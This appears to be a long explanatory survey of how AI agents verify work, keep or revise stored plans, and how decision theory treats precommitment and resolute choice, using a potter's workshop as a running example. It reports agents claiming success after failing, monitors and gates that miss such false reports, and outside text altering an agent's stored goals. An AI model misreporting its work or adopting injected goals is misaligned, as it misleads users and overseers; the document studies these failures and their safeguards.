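WeaveBench provides better evidence than OSWorld 2.0, because both versions used Claude Code with the same model. On OSWorld 2.0, the scaffold could use the command line while the baseline had only the screen. Ma and colleagues report no ablations (tests with one component removed), so the effect of the audits can't be separated from that of fresh contexts or smaller subtasks. Extra computation may also have helped on WeaveBench, where the scaffold used 2.3 times as many tokens as the baseline, but it can't explain the gain on Terminal-Bench, where the scaffold used 24% fewer. The auditor accounted for 19% to 38% of the tokens, and the manager for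 at most 8%.

Audits help less when the conditions for success are unclear. On Terminal-Bench's data-science tasks, success fell from 79% to 67%, although this category had only 24 runs. Ma and colleagues explain that if the manager misreads a requirement, the auditor may confirm a wrong answer. It may also confirm an outdated state if old evidence remains in the record after the user supplies new information.

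### Checking the saved data at the end

StateAct's main agent uses code to read and change files and application data, and passes tasks that require the screen to another agent. StateAct checks the work only when the main agent tries to finish. At that point, the scaffold starts a separate model call, the finish gate, with the user's original request and access to the computer. The gate doesn't receive the agent's history, plan or explanation of why the work is complete.

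In the calendar example from Yang and colleagues, the Downloads folder contained a complete copy of the events. The gate checked the calendar's own data, found only eight events, and rejected the result. It is instructed to find the file or database that the user's request concerns, and not to accept evidence found only in another file the agent has made. After a rejection, the agent can repair the work and try again, for up to three rounds.

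A check at the end takes less work than an audit after every subtask, but it finds errors later. StateAct's gate would detect the potter's six missing events only after the agent had booked the hall and invited the students. The agent could still correct the calendar, but the invitations would already have been sent.

There is good reason to give a checker access to the data. Advani asked five judge models to identify false reports from transcripts of the customer-service runs. The score was the chance that a judge would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65. Judges tended to believe confident wording, but they also did poorly when they saw only the user's requests and the tool outputs, without the agent's words. Claude Code's `/goal` command has a similar weakness,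 since its checking model reads only the conversation.

Yang and colleagues tested StateAct on the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the main model. They also tested it with parts of the scaffold removed. The average score gives credit for partly completed tasks.

| Version | Tasks completed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot-based agent | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| StateAct | 26.9% | 61.6% |
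| Without the finish gate | 23.1% | 57.5% |
| Without compaction and the stored plan | 21.3% | 58.7% |
| Main agent operates the screen itself | 18.5% | 51.3% |

StateAct cost about $7.80 per task, compared with $72 for the screenshot-based agent. Working directly with the data made the largest difference. The gate added four completed tasks, and compaction and the stored plan together added six. Both gains are small, and the test doesn't show how much of the gain of six came from the plan.

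### What StateAct's gate misses

The agent submitted a result to the gate in 105 of the 108 tasks. The table compares the gate's final verdicts with the benchmark's scoring.

| Gate's verdict | Fully correct results | Flawed results |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 28 | 68 |
| Rejected | 1 | 8 |

The gate was nearly always right when it rejected a result, but it passed 68 of the 76 flawed ones. Of the results it passed, 29% were fully correct, compared with 28% of all the results it received, so its final approval was almost no evidence that the work was correct. The gate was more useful earlier, when it sent 28 tasks back for repair and six of those ended in full success.

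Yang and colleagues attribute most of the wrong passes to errors in values or reasoning. They judged that a check for structural faults, such as a missing file or unsaved changes, could have caught only 14 of them. The gate has no independent answer to compare with the agent's, so if it reads the same source and interprets it the same way, it reaches the same wrong conclusion.

Suppose the import saves all 14 markets, but the agent reads "5/6" as 5 June when the organiser meant 6 May. The gate may count 14 events, read the dates the same way and approve the calendar. Withholding the agent's explanation doesn't prevent this, because both models can misread the date independently. The gate caught the outdated sales lead because a newer email contradicted the old record. The potter could provide similar evidence by stating in her request that the Faenza market is on 6 May.

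Application-specific checks can test values more reliably than StateAct's gate, but someone has to write them and know the right values. The gate works on any task without this preparation.

### Changes that come from outside text

Outside text, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, can also alter an agent's stored goals or notes, whether or not someone intended it to. A later session may then treat the altered entry as the user's own. To prevent this, the record would have to show who had the authority to set the goal. Checking that an entry has a source isn't enough, because the outside text is itself a source.

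The usual safeguards are restricted write access, version history and human review. With restricted write access, the agent can update its progress notes, but only the user can change the goal. Version history shows when an entry changed and lets the user restore the earlier text, provided the agent can't rewrite the history. Human review is most useful before actions that are hard to undo. Yu and colleagues recommend validation or human oversight where mistakes would be serious. The potter could let her agent update the task list freely, but require her approval before it changes the rule about accounts or pays a deposit.

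## When to keep, repair or abandon a stored plan

A stored plan that was correct when the model wrote it can stop fitting the facts. Suppose the potter's agent has chosen a hall for her workshop, and the hall floods. The agent can find another hall and keep the rest of the plan, write a new plan, or give up on the workshop. Many scaffolds leave this choice to the model each time, but a scaffold can include a rule for making it, just as it includes the plan.

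### When an agent may drop a goal

Researchers studied such rules long before language models, in work on belief-desire-intention agents. These agents keep separate records of what they take to be true, what they want and what they have committed to doing. The approach draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intentions as partial plans.

Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990) specified when an agent can drop a goal. An agent keeps what they call a persistent goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is impossible. Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) then defined three strengths of commitment. The table applies them to the workshop, assuming that the agent's goals follow the potter's wishes.

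| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until | No hall is available | The potter loses interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | Keeps trying | Keeps trying |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes it can | Stops | Keeps trying |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | Stops | Stops |

The open-minded agent stops in both cases because Rao and Georgeff don't allow an agent to have a goal that it believes is unachievable. They also describe an agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Such an agent would let the potter change what her web shop sells, but it would keep using payment company A as long as A could do the job, whatever A charged.

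Current scaffolds use versions of these rules. Claude Code's `/goal` command ends when a checking model judges that the condition has been met or is impossible. This is close to a persistent goal. In Codex, the model can end a goal only by marking it complete. This resembles blind commitment, except that the user can clear the goal and the program stops when the budget runs out.

All three rules depend on what the agent believes. Rao and Georgeff could prove that their agents actually achieve their intentions only by assuming that the agents' beliefs are true. Advani found that agents often report success after failing. An agent that believed such a report would drop its goal under any of the three rules.

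### How often to reconsider

An agent also needs a rule for how often to check whether its plan still makes sense. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear while the agent tries to reach them. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they spent less time deliberating. When it changed fast, they could keep heading for a hole that had already gone, and cautious agents did better.

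BabyAGI was cautious in this sense, because it rewrote its queue after every task, and BabyCatAGI was bold. The main drawback of reconsidering in Tileworld was the time it took, but a language model's choices also shift with its context, so each time it reviews a plan, the recent history could lead it to change the plan for no good reason.

### Repairing shallow damage and replanning after deep damage

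Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out mathematically which response is best once something in a plan has broken. The model starts from the number of remaining actions, *n*, and a graph *G* of which actions depend on which. The footprint of the damage consists of the broken actions and everything that depends on them, directly or indirectly. Its share of the plan is the effective depth, *d*. A scaffold could apply the rule like this:

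```
footprint ← broken actions + all actions that depend on them
d         ← size(footprint) / n
repair    ← V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ · n · δ_R(d)
replan    ← V − c_P − σ · n · δ_P
abandon   ← W
choose the option with the highest value
```

*V* is the value of completing the best plan still available, and *W* is the value of giving up, perhaps by handing the task to a person. Δ is the quality lost by patching the old plan instead of using the best one. The two *c* terms are the effort of working out the repair or the new plan. The two distances δ measure how much each option changes the plan, per action. σ is the burden that each unit of change places on the people and programs that rely on the plan, such as the hall's owner or the students.

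As the damage gets deeper, repair takes more work and gives a worse plan, while the value of replanning stays the same. Repair therefore beats replanning only when the damage is shallower than a single threshold, *d\**. If the penalty for departing from the stored plan is high enough, repair is better at every depth.

The shape of the plan affects the depth. If one action breaks, and each is equally likely to be the one, the expected footprint is

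1 + *R*(*G*)/*n*

where *R*(*G*) is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other. The 1 is the broken action itself, and the fraction is the average number of actions that depend on it.

### Six actions in one chain or two

Suppose the workshop plan has six steps: choose a hall, agree a date with its owner, book a guest teacher for that date, write the programme with the teacher, print it and post it. Each step depends on all the earlier ones, so there are 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 dependent pairs. The expected footprint is 1 + 15/6 = 3.5 actions, which gives a depth of 3.5/6 ≈ 0.58.

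Another six-step plan has two separate chains. In one, the agent chooses a hall, agrees a date and invites the students. In the other, it chooses a glaze, orders it and arranges a test firing. Each chain has three dependent pairs, making six in total, so the expected footprint is 1 + 6/6 = 2 actions, a depth of 0.33.

Suppose a new plan takes 2 units of effort, while a repair takes *d* units and lowers the plan's quality by 4*d*. With no stability penalty, the two options are equal when 5*d* = 2, so repair is better when *d* is below 0.40. At these average depths, the agent should repair the plan that has two chains and replace the plan that has one.

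If the stability weight is 0.5 and the distance per action is 0.8 for a new plan and 0.5*d* for a repair, six actions add 2.4 to the total for replanning and 1.5*d* to the total for repair. The totals are equal when 6.5*d* = 4.4, which raises the threshold to 0.68, so the agent should repair both plans. For the single chain, the decision changes at a stability weight of about 0.30.

Averages are useful for comparing plans before the work starts. Once something has broken, the agent often knows what it was, and the position of that step in the chain can matter more than the average:

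| Broken step in the single chain | Depth | No stability price | Price of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a hall | 1.00 | Replan | Replan |
| Agree a date | 0.83 | Replan | Replan |
| Engage a teacher | 0.67 | Replan | Repair |
| Write the programme | 0.50 | Replan | Repair |
| Print it | 0.33 | Repair | Repair |
| Post it | 0.17 | Repair | Repair |

The depth is a worst case. If another hall is free on the same date, the agent can change the hall and keep most of the other steps.

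A stability penalty can also lead an agent to abandon a goal. Suppose the workshop is worth 10 and giving up is worth 6. Without the penalty, a new plan is worth 10 − 2 = 8. The penalty subtracts another 2.4, leaving 5.6, which is less than the value of giving up, so the agent never replans. It repairs damage up to a depth of 0.62 and abandons the workshop beyond that. If the hall floods, the agent would then cancel the workshop, even though the penalty was meant to protect the teacher and the students from changes.

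A scaffold can calculate the depth from the plan's graph and read the amount of computation from its logs. People have to decide how much weight to give stability. The loss of quality is the hardest to measure because it requires trying both repair and replanning on the same disruption.

### Repair and replanning on disrupted trips

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of revising a travel itinerary after a flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable. In full replanning, a language model extracted the traveller's requirements and a solver searched for a new trip. In repair, a program with no language model replaced the part of the plan around the failed action, and widened the repair if that didn't work. In local editing, a language model added, replaced or deleted individual items. The language model in the table is Gemini 3.8 Flash.

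| Method | Success, one disruption | Itinerary kept | Success, two or three disruptions | Itinerary kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | 97.0% | 65% | 93.0% | 57% |
| Repair program | 96.8% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% |
| Local editing | 87.8% | 93% | 67.0% | 86% |

After one disruption, replanning and repair succeeded equally often, but replanning made 6.6 changes on average and repair made one. This fits Tewari's assumption that replanning changes the old plan more than repair does. The difference may be larger than necessary because nothing rewarded the replanner for staying close to the old trip.

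Replanning did better than repair after several disruptions, which is consistent with Tewari's threshold if those disruptions did deeper damage. But the two tests used different trips, and the repair program ran out of time in 12 of its 22 failures. Tewari matched these results to the model by eye, without fitting any of its parameters. The paper's numerical checks confirm its mathematics but involve no working agents.

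In 125 of the cases with one disruption, no valid trip existed because the traveller required a hotel that had become unavailable. The repair program identified all 125, as did both methods with Gemini. Full replanning with DeepSeek V4 Flash identified 68%, and local editing with Qwen 3.8 Flash identified 48%. A single-minded agent that can't tell when its goal is impossible will keep pursuing it, much like a blindly committed agent.

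### Plans that break repeatedly

Tewari also models an agent whose plan fits the world less and less well as disruptions accumulate. Since every revision carries a penalty, the best policy is to tolerate small mismatches and keep a plan the agent would no longer choose if it were starting again. Each repair also adds to what Tewari calls "patch debt", the growing penalty for working with a patched plan. If this debt can grow large enough, the agent should eventually stop repairing and write a new plan.

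In 22 of Tewari's 25 numerical cases, more frequent disruptions made it best to tolerate a larger mismatch, because the next disruption would soon spoil a repair. Kinny and Georgeff found that cautious agents do better in fast-changing worlds, but a cautious agent in Tileworld gains by finding out what has changed, whereas Tewari's agent always knows how badly its plan fits and uses resources only to change it. A fast-changing world may therefore call for frequent checks but not equally frequent revisions.

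Checks use resources too, and Tewari shows that measuring the damage is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. For example, if the agent knows that one of the first two steps in the single chain has broken, it doesn't need to find out which, because it should replan in either case.

### When a new plan costs nothing

Language models have made new plans easy to produce. If replanning in the workshop example takes no effort and there is no stability price, the threshold falls to zero, and the agent should write a new plan after any damage. With a stability price of 0.5, the threshold is still 0.37, so the agent would repair the plan with two chains at its average depth. Tewari concludes that an agent that can replan without effort should keep an old plan only for the sake of others who rely on it.

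This result assumes that replanning always produces the best available plan, but an extension in Tewari's appendix allows a new plan to fail. Suppose this happens one time in ten and leaves the potter with the 6 from giving up instead of the 10 from the workshop. This risk lowers the expected value of replanning by 0.4, which raises the threshold from zero to 0.08 even if nobody else relies on the plan. An unreliable planner is a second reason to keep an old plan, though a weak one in this example.

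The result also assumes that the planner values each plan the same from one decision to the next, but a language model's preferences can shift. Suppose the potter's shop uses payment company A, and converting it to B, or back again, takes work worth 1. In the second session, the model's context leads it to value B at 2 more than A, and in the third session, A at 2 more than B. Each switch looks like a gain of 1 at the time. After both, the shop is back with A, and the agent has done work worth 2 for nothing. Keeping the first plan would have been better, even though writing the plans took no work and no other person relied on them.

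Tewari's conclusion could still hold if we count the agent's later sessions among the "others" who rely on the plan. The stability price would then offset the model's tendency to overvalue whatever its current context favours, rather than measure the inconvenience to the hall's owner or the students. In this example, any stability price above 1 per switch would prevent both conversions.

Such a charge also protects the first choice, which may have been as arbitrary as the later ones. That may not matter much, because Trhlik and colleagues found that context changed models' choices most when the options were close. When A and B are nearly equal, the potter loses little by keeping either. If A's fees doubled, the gain from switching could easily exceed the charge. The charge works less well when a shift in context produces a strong preference, because the program can't distinguish that preference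 from one based on a good reason.

### How far ahead to commit

An agent that can't see the whole situation must also decide how much of its plan to base on guesses. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao et al., 2026) tests this with a game in which the agent has to reach a coin in a nine-room building. The agent knows which room has the coin but not how the rooms connect. A conservative agent plans only as far as its observations allow. An aggressive agent guesses the missing connections, plans the whole route and replans when a move fails.

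In some runs, the aggressive agent also received statistics about the buildings, for example that one room was west of another 83% of the time. The table gives per-game averages for three models, weighted by the number of games at each route length. Nearly all the agents found the coin.

| Agent | Failed attempts | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Aggressive, no statistics | 2.8 | 3.8 |
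| Aggressive, with statistics | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Committing to a whole route saved about 40% of the calls when the agent had the statistics, but without them it saved little and caused many failures. The conservative agent never received the statistics, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from committing and how much from knowing more. The statistics were also perfectly accurate for the set of buildings in the test, and an agent's background knowledge is seldom that accurate.

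Models tended to treat these probabilities almost as facts. In a version where the model wrote a formal map and a separate program computed the route, Gemini 3 Flash sometimes put a likely connection back on the map after observing that it didn't exist. It contradicted known facts 0.79 times per game when it had the statistics, compared with 0.47 when it didn't. This is a problem for any rule under which an agent keeps its plan until it believes the plan has failed, because the agent may see evidence of failure without changing its belief.

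Huang and colleagues also tried a mixed rule, in which the agent plans aggressively at first and becomes conservative after a set number of failures. When the model planned the route directly, the rule reduced failed attempts and needed almost as few calls as the aggressive agent did. The results with formal maps were less consistent. Huang and colleagues recommend committing to a plan for longer when mistakes are easier to undo. The potter's agent could guess freely while searching for halls but should confirm the date before paying a deposit.

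### Agents that settle too early

Early commitment is hard to detect from an agent's answers. Mehta and Datta (2026, *When Agents Commit Too Soon*) looked for it in the activations of Llama-3.1-70B. They ran the model ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for information, and compared its activations at the fourth step. Questions with more similar activations across runs also had less variation in run length (*r* = −0.35).

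Most of this association came from the runs having read similar documents, and it disappeared when Mehta and Datta controlled for the full text. Similarity also didn't indicate whether the agent was right. It averaged 0.90 on questions that the model usually answered correctly and 0.93 on questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that was not statistically significant. An agent that reaches the same plan in several runs may therefore be repeating the same mistake.

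Mehta and Datta then added an instruction to commit to one strategy after the third step. Run lengths varied 28% less than with filler text of the same length, but accuracy was about the same (90.8% and 90.2%). Run lengths varied only 15% less than with the ordinary agent, and this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. An instruction to commit may make an agent steadier, but these results show no sign that it makes the agent choose a better strategy.

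### Blocking and undoing commitments

*DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for reconsideration to Open Deep Research, an open-source agent that searches the web and writes reports. A graph records which claims, plans and draft passages depend on which evidence. Before the agent accepts a conclusion, GPT-4o predicts how accepting it would change the graph. The program then averages three scores from 0 to 1: how far the conclusion would narrow the alternatives, how much contrary evidence it would set aside, and how much work reversing it would take. It multiplies the average by the estimated chance that later research won't expose a mistake, and blocks the conclusion if the result is above 0.35.

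For example, scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 average 0.6. If later research has an 80% chance of missing a mistake, the risk is 0.48 and the program blocks the conclusion. If the chance is 50%, the risk is 0.30 and the agent may accept it.

The program also checks for strong evidence against conclusions the agent has already accepted. When it finds enough, it withdraws the conclusion and marks the plans and drafts that depended on it as out of date, but keeps anything that has independent support. This is similar to repairing the footprint in Tewari's model while leaving the rest of the plan unchanged.

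Abaskohi and colleagues tested the two parts separately, with GPT-4o as the research agent. They counted a commitment as premature if later evidence from the same run invalidated it. They measured recall on the DRBench benchmark as the share of expected findings that appeared in the report.

| Version | Premature commitments | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Open Deep Research | 31.7% | 16.2% |
| Undoing only | 31.2% | 17.8% |
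| Blocking only | 14.5% | 19.0% |
| Both | 13.1% | 19.6% |

Blocking accounts for nearly all of the fall in premature commitments, but undoing could hardly have lowered that figure, because a commitment still counts as premature if the program later withdraws it. Recall is a better basis for comparing the two, and undoing alone produced nearly half of the full gain in recall. The premature-commitment figures also rely on the same evidence thresholds that DeepRewind uses to withdraw conclusions, so they partly measure how well the system meets its own standard.

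When the agent began with the least plausible of five hypotheses, 46.4% of the original system's commitments were premature, compared with 20.2% for DeepRewind. When it began with the most plausible, the figures were 24.0% and 8.5%. The extra control added 14% to the running time.

DeepRewind can withdraw conclusions easily because they exist only in the agent's records. If the potter's agent learned that 5 June was a market day, a similar program could mark the hall booking and the invitations as out of date, but it couldn't recover the deposit or unsend the emails. For actions like these, blocking a doubtful commitment beforehand is much more useful than withdrawing it later.

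## Precommitment and resolute choice in decision theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines a dynamic choice problem as one in which a series of choices serves someone's concerns badly, even though each choice seems to serve them well. Economists and philosophers have proposed two main remedies, precommitment and resolute choice. A person who precommits acts early to remove a later option or change its payoff. A resolute chooser keeps to her plan even though she now prefers to abandon it and nothing forces her to continue.

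### Preferences that reverse with time

Suppose a gallery owes the potter for a set of bowls. She can take €600 in week 10 or €1,000 in week 12. She values a future payment at its amount divided by one plus the number of weeks until it arrives.

| Payment | Value to her today | Value in week 8 | Value in week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €600 in week 10 | €55 | €200 | €600 |
| €1,000 in week 12 | €77 | €200 | €333 |

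Today she prefers the larger payment. By week 8 she values the two equally, and in week 10 she prefers the €600, although the gallery's offer hasn't changed and she has learned nothing new. If she takes the €600, she goes against her plan, and by week 12 she will probably regret it. Experiments suggest that such reversals are common in people and other animals.

Impatience alone doesn't cause them. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that people who keep re-evaluating their plans will stick to them only if they discount the future at a constant rate. The weight they give to something *t* periods away must have the form

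λ(*t*) = *k*ᵗ

If the potter valued each payment 10% less for every week of delay, in week 10 the later payment would be worth €810 to her, and she would wait. At 25% a week it would be worth €562.50, and she would take the €600. At either rate, she would make the same choice today as in week 10, because the ratio between the values of the two payments stays the same.

Strotz also distinguished between a date and how far away it is. He might value champagne more on 26 September than on other days because it is his birthday. That preference is the same in June and in August, so it can't make him change his plans. The weight he gives the champagne can do that only if it depends on how far away his birthday is.

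### Preferences that run in a circle

Stable preferences can also cause problems if they are circular. In the encyclopedia's example, Alex prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to exchange a computer for one he prefers. He starts with C and $100. He pays a dollar to exchange C for B, another to exchange B for A, and a third to exchange A for C, which leaves him with his original computer and $97. Decision theorists call this a money pump, and many of them take it as evidence that circular preferences are irrational.

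Foresight can sometimes stop the money pump. Suppose Alex knows that up to three offers are coming and that they end if he refuses one. He foresees that if he gets A, he will exchange it for C. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him with C and $97, while refusing it would leave him with B and $99, which he prefers. So he accepts the first offer and refuses the second.

But other versions work even on people with foresight. Suppose Alex owns one computer of each type and will get all three offers whatever he does. Refusing one offer no longer prevents the next, and each exchange improves his collection by his own standards, whether or not he makes the others. He accepts all three and ends up paying $3 for the same collection he started with.

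Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer has the same structure without any trader. A person wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, each delivering slightly more electric current than the one below. Once a week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to move up and take the money. After 1,000 steps he has $10 million and is in excruciating pain, and he would rather be back at 0 without the money. Quinn thought most people were in a similar position. For example, someone who enjoys food may want to avoid gaining weight, but one more bite never makes a visible difference.

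### One decision tree, three ways of choosing

Suppose the gallery also lets the potter sign a form today that fixes the later payment, for a fee of €100. She then has two decisions to make:

```
Today: sign the form?
├─ yes ──────────────────────────→ €900 in week 12
└─ no ──→ Week 10: take the money?
          ├─ yes ────────────────→ €600 in week 10
          └─ no ─────────────────→ €1,000 in week 12
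```

DesRoches's *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics* compares three ways of choosing taken from the philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier.

A naive (or myopic) chooser picks the plan that looks best now, without asking whether it will still look best later. The potter decides to wait for the €1,000 and sees no reason to pay for the form. In week 10 she changes her mind and takes €600.

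A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the last decision. The potter foresees that she will take the €600 in week 10, so the branch that ends in €1,000 is not available to her. Her choice today is therefore between €900 in week 12 and €600 in week 10, and she signs.

A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then carries it out. The potter doesn't sign, and in week 10 she waits, although at that moment she would rather have the money.

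| Way of choosing | She receives | Value judged today | Value judged in week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | €600 in week 10 | €55 | €600 |
| Sophisticated | €900 in week 12 | €69 | €300 |
| Resolute | €1,000 in week 12 | €77 | €333 |

The resolute chooser earns the most money and does best by today's values, but the naive chooser does best by the values of week 10. Strotz thought this made it hard to say what is good for such a person, because an individual over time is like "an infinity of individuals" with conflicting interests. He asked which date's wishes should count when someone sets up an irrevocable trust and later tries to revoke it.

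Without the form, the sophisticated potter would also end up with €600, but she would know this in advance. The naive potter might order a €1,000 pottery wheel for delivery in week 12, but the sophisticated potter would not. Strotz called her approach consistent planning, which means choosing the best of the plans one will actually follow.

### Precommitment by penalty and by removing an option

Signing the form is a precommitment. Strotz described how people can precommit either by binding themselves irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for their future selves if they misbehave.

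A penalty lowers the payoff from taking the money early. If doing so meant paying a friend €300 on the spot, the potter would have €300 left in week 10. Waiting is worth €333 to her then, so she would wait. Any penalty above €267 would be enough, and if it works she never has to pay it. Strotz's examples include Christmas clubs, which are savings schemes that people join despite low returns. He also chose to spread his nine-month academic salary over twelve months, giving up interest he could have used.

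Removing an option is more drastic than penalizing it. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. A penalty would not have helped, because he would not have cared about a fine while he was listening. Strotz opened his article with this passage, and the social theorist Jon Elster named two books after it, *Ulysses and the Sirens* and *Ulysses Unbound*.

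Both forms require foresight. Ulysses knew beforehand what the song would do to him. The naive potter could use the same form as the sophisticated potter, but she doesn't because she expects to wait anyway.

Precommitment also requires a device, and devices have drawbacks. Ulysses needed a rope, a mast and a crew. DesRoches describes Joe, who wants to choose fruit in a cafeteria but knows that the cake will tempt him. A sophisticated Joe drinks a litre of water beforehand to reduce his craving, so he chooses the fruit but is uncomfortable. A resolute Joe chooses the fruit without needing the water.

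Finally, the later self must be unable to undo the arrangement. Ulysses' crew had wax in their ears, so they could hear neither the song nor his pleas. A weaker barrier can be enough if it outlasts the temptation. The encyclopedia's example is a pension scheme that people can leave only with a month's notice. The potter prefers the early payment only from week 8 onwards. If cancelling the form required more than two weeks' notice, she would have to give notice before week 8, while she still wanted to wait.

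A device that the later self can't undo binds her even when she has good reason to change the plan. Suppose the potter's kiln breaks in week 10, and a €300 repair would save an order worth €900 that week. With the penalty, she could take the €600, pay her friend and repair the kiln. With the signed form, she would have no money until week 12. Strotz thought that people don't precommit more often mainly because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities. They will even pay to keep their options open.

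### McClennen, Gauthier and Bratman on keeping to a plan

McClennen, Gauthier and Michael Bratman all argue that a rational person can often do without precommitment devices. In their view, adopting a plan can change what it is rational to do later, even if the payoffs stay the same, though they disagree about when this happens.

McClennen defends resolute choice on practical grounds. *Connections* (1990), a chapter of his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, presents it as a solution to the inconsistency over time of people who don't evaluate risky options as standard expected utility theory requires. As DesRoches explains McClennen's condition of intrapersonal optimality, people should choose resolutely if both their present and their future selves would otherwise miss out on a benefit. The potter meets this condition when the alternative is to sign. Waiting without the form is worth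 more than signing, both by today's values (€77 against €69) and by those of week 10 (€333 against €300). The €100 fee is a pure loss to both selves, and the only reason to pay it is that they can't rely on each other.

For Gauthier, the aim of rational choice is for one's life to go as well as possible. He argues that a rational person follows the way of deliberating that best serves this aim, and need not always pick the action that best serves it. This way of deliberating may include keeping to earlier plans.

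Gauthier sets a limit, as summarised by MacIntosh (2022), that it is never rational to act on an intention if one expects to end up worse off than if one had never formed it. If the gallery announced in week 10 that it could pay only €500 in week 12, the potter should drop her plan and take the €600. By the same test, people should not carry out a costly threat that has failed, because they would be worse off than if they had never made it.

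In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman describes people as planners with limited resources who need to coordinate their activities. They can't reconsider every question each time they could act, so their intentions should have some stability, which he defines as rational resistance to reconsideration. Much of this resistance is habit, because people who follow a plan usually do so without asking whether to reconsider it. Bratman judges such habits partly by their results, but he limits this approach to avoid "rule-worship", J. J. C. Smart's name for obeying a useful rule even where breaking it would clearly be better.

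This kind of stability helps even without temptation. John Broome discusses Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose obedience and Isaac's life are so different in value that neither option is better, nor are they equally good. Abraham may reasonably set out for the mountain, and at its foot he may just as reasonably turn back. But turning back there is worse than never having set out, because he has already damaged his son's trust. He avoids that worse outcome if he treats his first decision as settled unless he finds a problem with it.

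For temptation, Bratman adds a no-regret condition. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, this means that at the end of the plan, the person would be glad if they had kept to it and would regret it if they had abandoned it. The potter probably satisfies both parts. In week 12 she will be glad to have €1,000 if she waited, and will wish she had waited if she took the €600.

### Why an earlier plan should bind a later self

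Strotz wrote that it is not rational for people to keep to a plan that is no longer the best one by their present values. In week 10, the potter can no longer sign the form, so even if waiting beats signing, her choice is now between €600 at once and a payment worth €333 to her.

McClennen's condition suggests a reply. The potter has this choice only because her earlier self relied on her to wait. If she is someone who takes the money, and knows it, she will sign the form whenever a gallery makes such an offer and lose €100 each time. Both her present and future selves gain from her being reliable. This is a good argument for becoming resolute, but a weaker one for waiting on a particular occasion, especially if she doesn't expect to face a similar choice again.

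The MIT notes describe a theory on which only the preferences at the time of the resolution count, and object that it makes a person "like a machine that is locked into the plan". Bratman instead has the potter look ahead in week 10 to how she will see the matter in week 12, so his reply doesn't rest on the authority of the past.

One can still ask why the potter's view in week 12 should outweigh her view in week 10. Bratman doesn't treat the no-regret condition as absolute, since regret can be misguided. In later work, he suggests that rationality may put pressure on her to change her present preference. If she did, she would keep to her plan without acting against what she wants at the time.

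### Kavka's toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's 1983 puzzle separates the benefit of having an intention from the benefit of acting on it. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. If the person has the intention at midnight, the money arrives in the morning, hours before they are due to drink the toxin, and they keep it whether or not they drink.

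Most people would accept a day of illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon they either have the money or don't, and drinking can only make them ill. Anyone who understands this at midnight will expect not to drink, and people can't intend to do something they are confident they won't do. A precommitment, such as a promise to pay a large fine for not drinking, would solve the problem, but Kavka's rules exclude such arrangements, as well as hypnosis.

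Gauthier and McClennen conclude that a rational person drinks the toxin. Someone who keeps to worthwhile plans can intend to drink it, and gets a million dollars and a day of illness, while someone who always chooses the best action available at the time can't form that intention and gets nothing. Drinking the toxin passes Gauthier's test because the person is still better off than if they had never formed the intention.

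Many philosophers find this conclusion absurd and count it against the theory. A person who drinks already has the million dollars and is choosing to be ill for nothing. Gauthier and McClennen can answer that only people who will drink get the money. However, this shows only that it is useful to be such a person, and it can also be useful to be irrational. In an example from Derek Parfit, a robber threatens a man's family, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but that doesn't make what he does under its influence rational.

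Bratman's no-regret condition doesn't support drinking the toxin. In the evening, a person who drank would be ill without having gained anything by it, and one who didn't would have no reason for regret. So one can defend resoluteness against temptation without accepting it in Kavka's case. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers widely agree that the self-torturer should stop at some point, but they don't widely agree that anyone should drink the toxin.

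### Stopping in time without keeping to a plan

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that resoluteness isn't what makes the self-torturer rational. In their version of the puzzle, each increase in the setting pays $100,000. Suppose the self-torturer plans to stop at setting 25, but changes her mind when she gets there and stops at 26. She is $100,000 richer, feels no difference and is still far better off than at the start. A theory that requires her to keep to her plan seems to imply that she acted irrationally, and they see no justification for calling her irrational.

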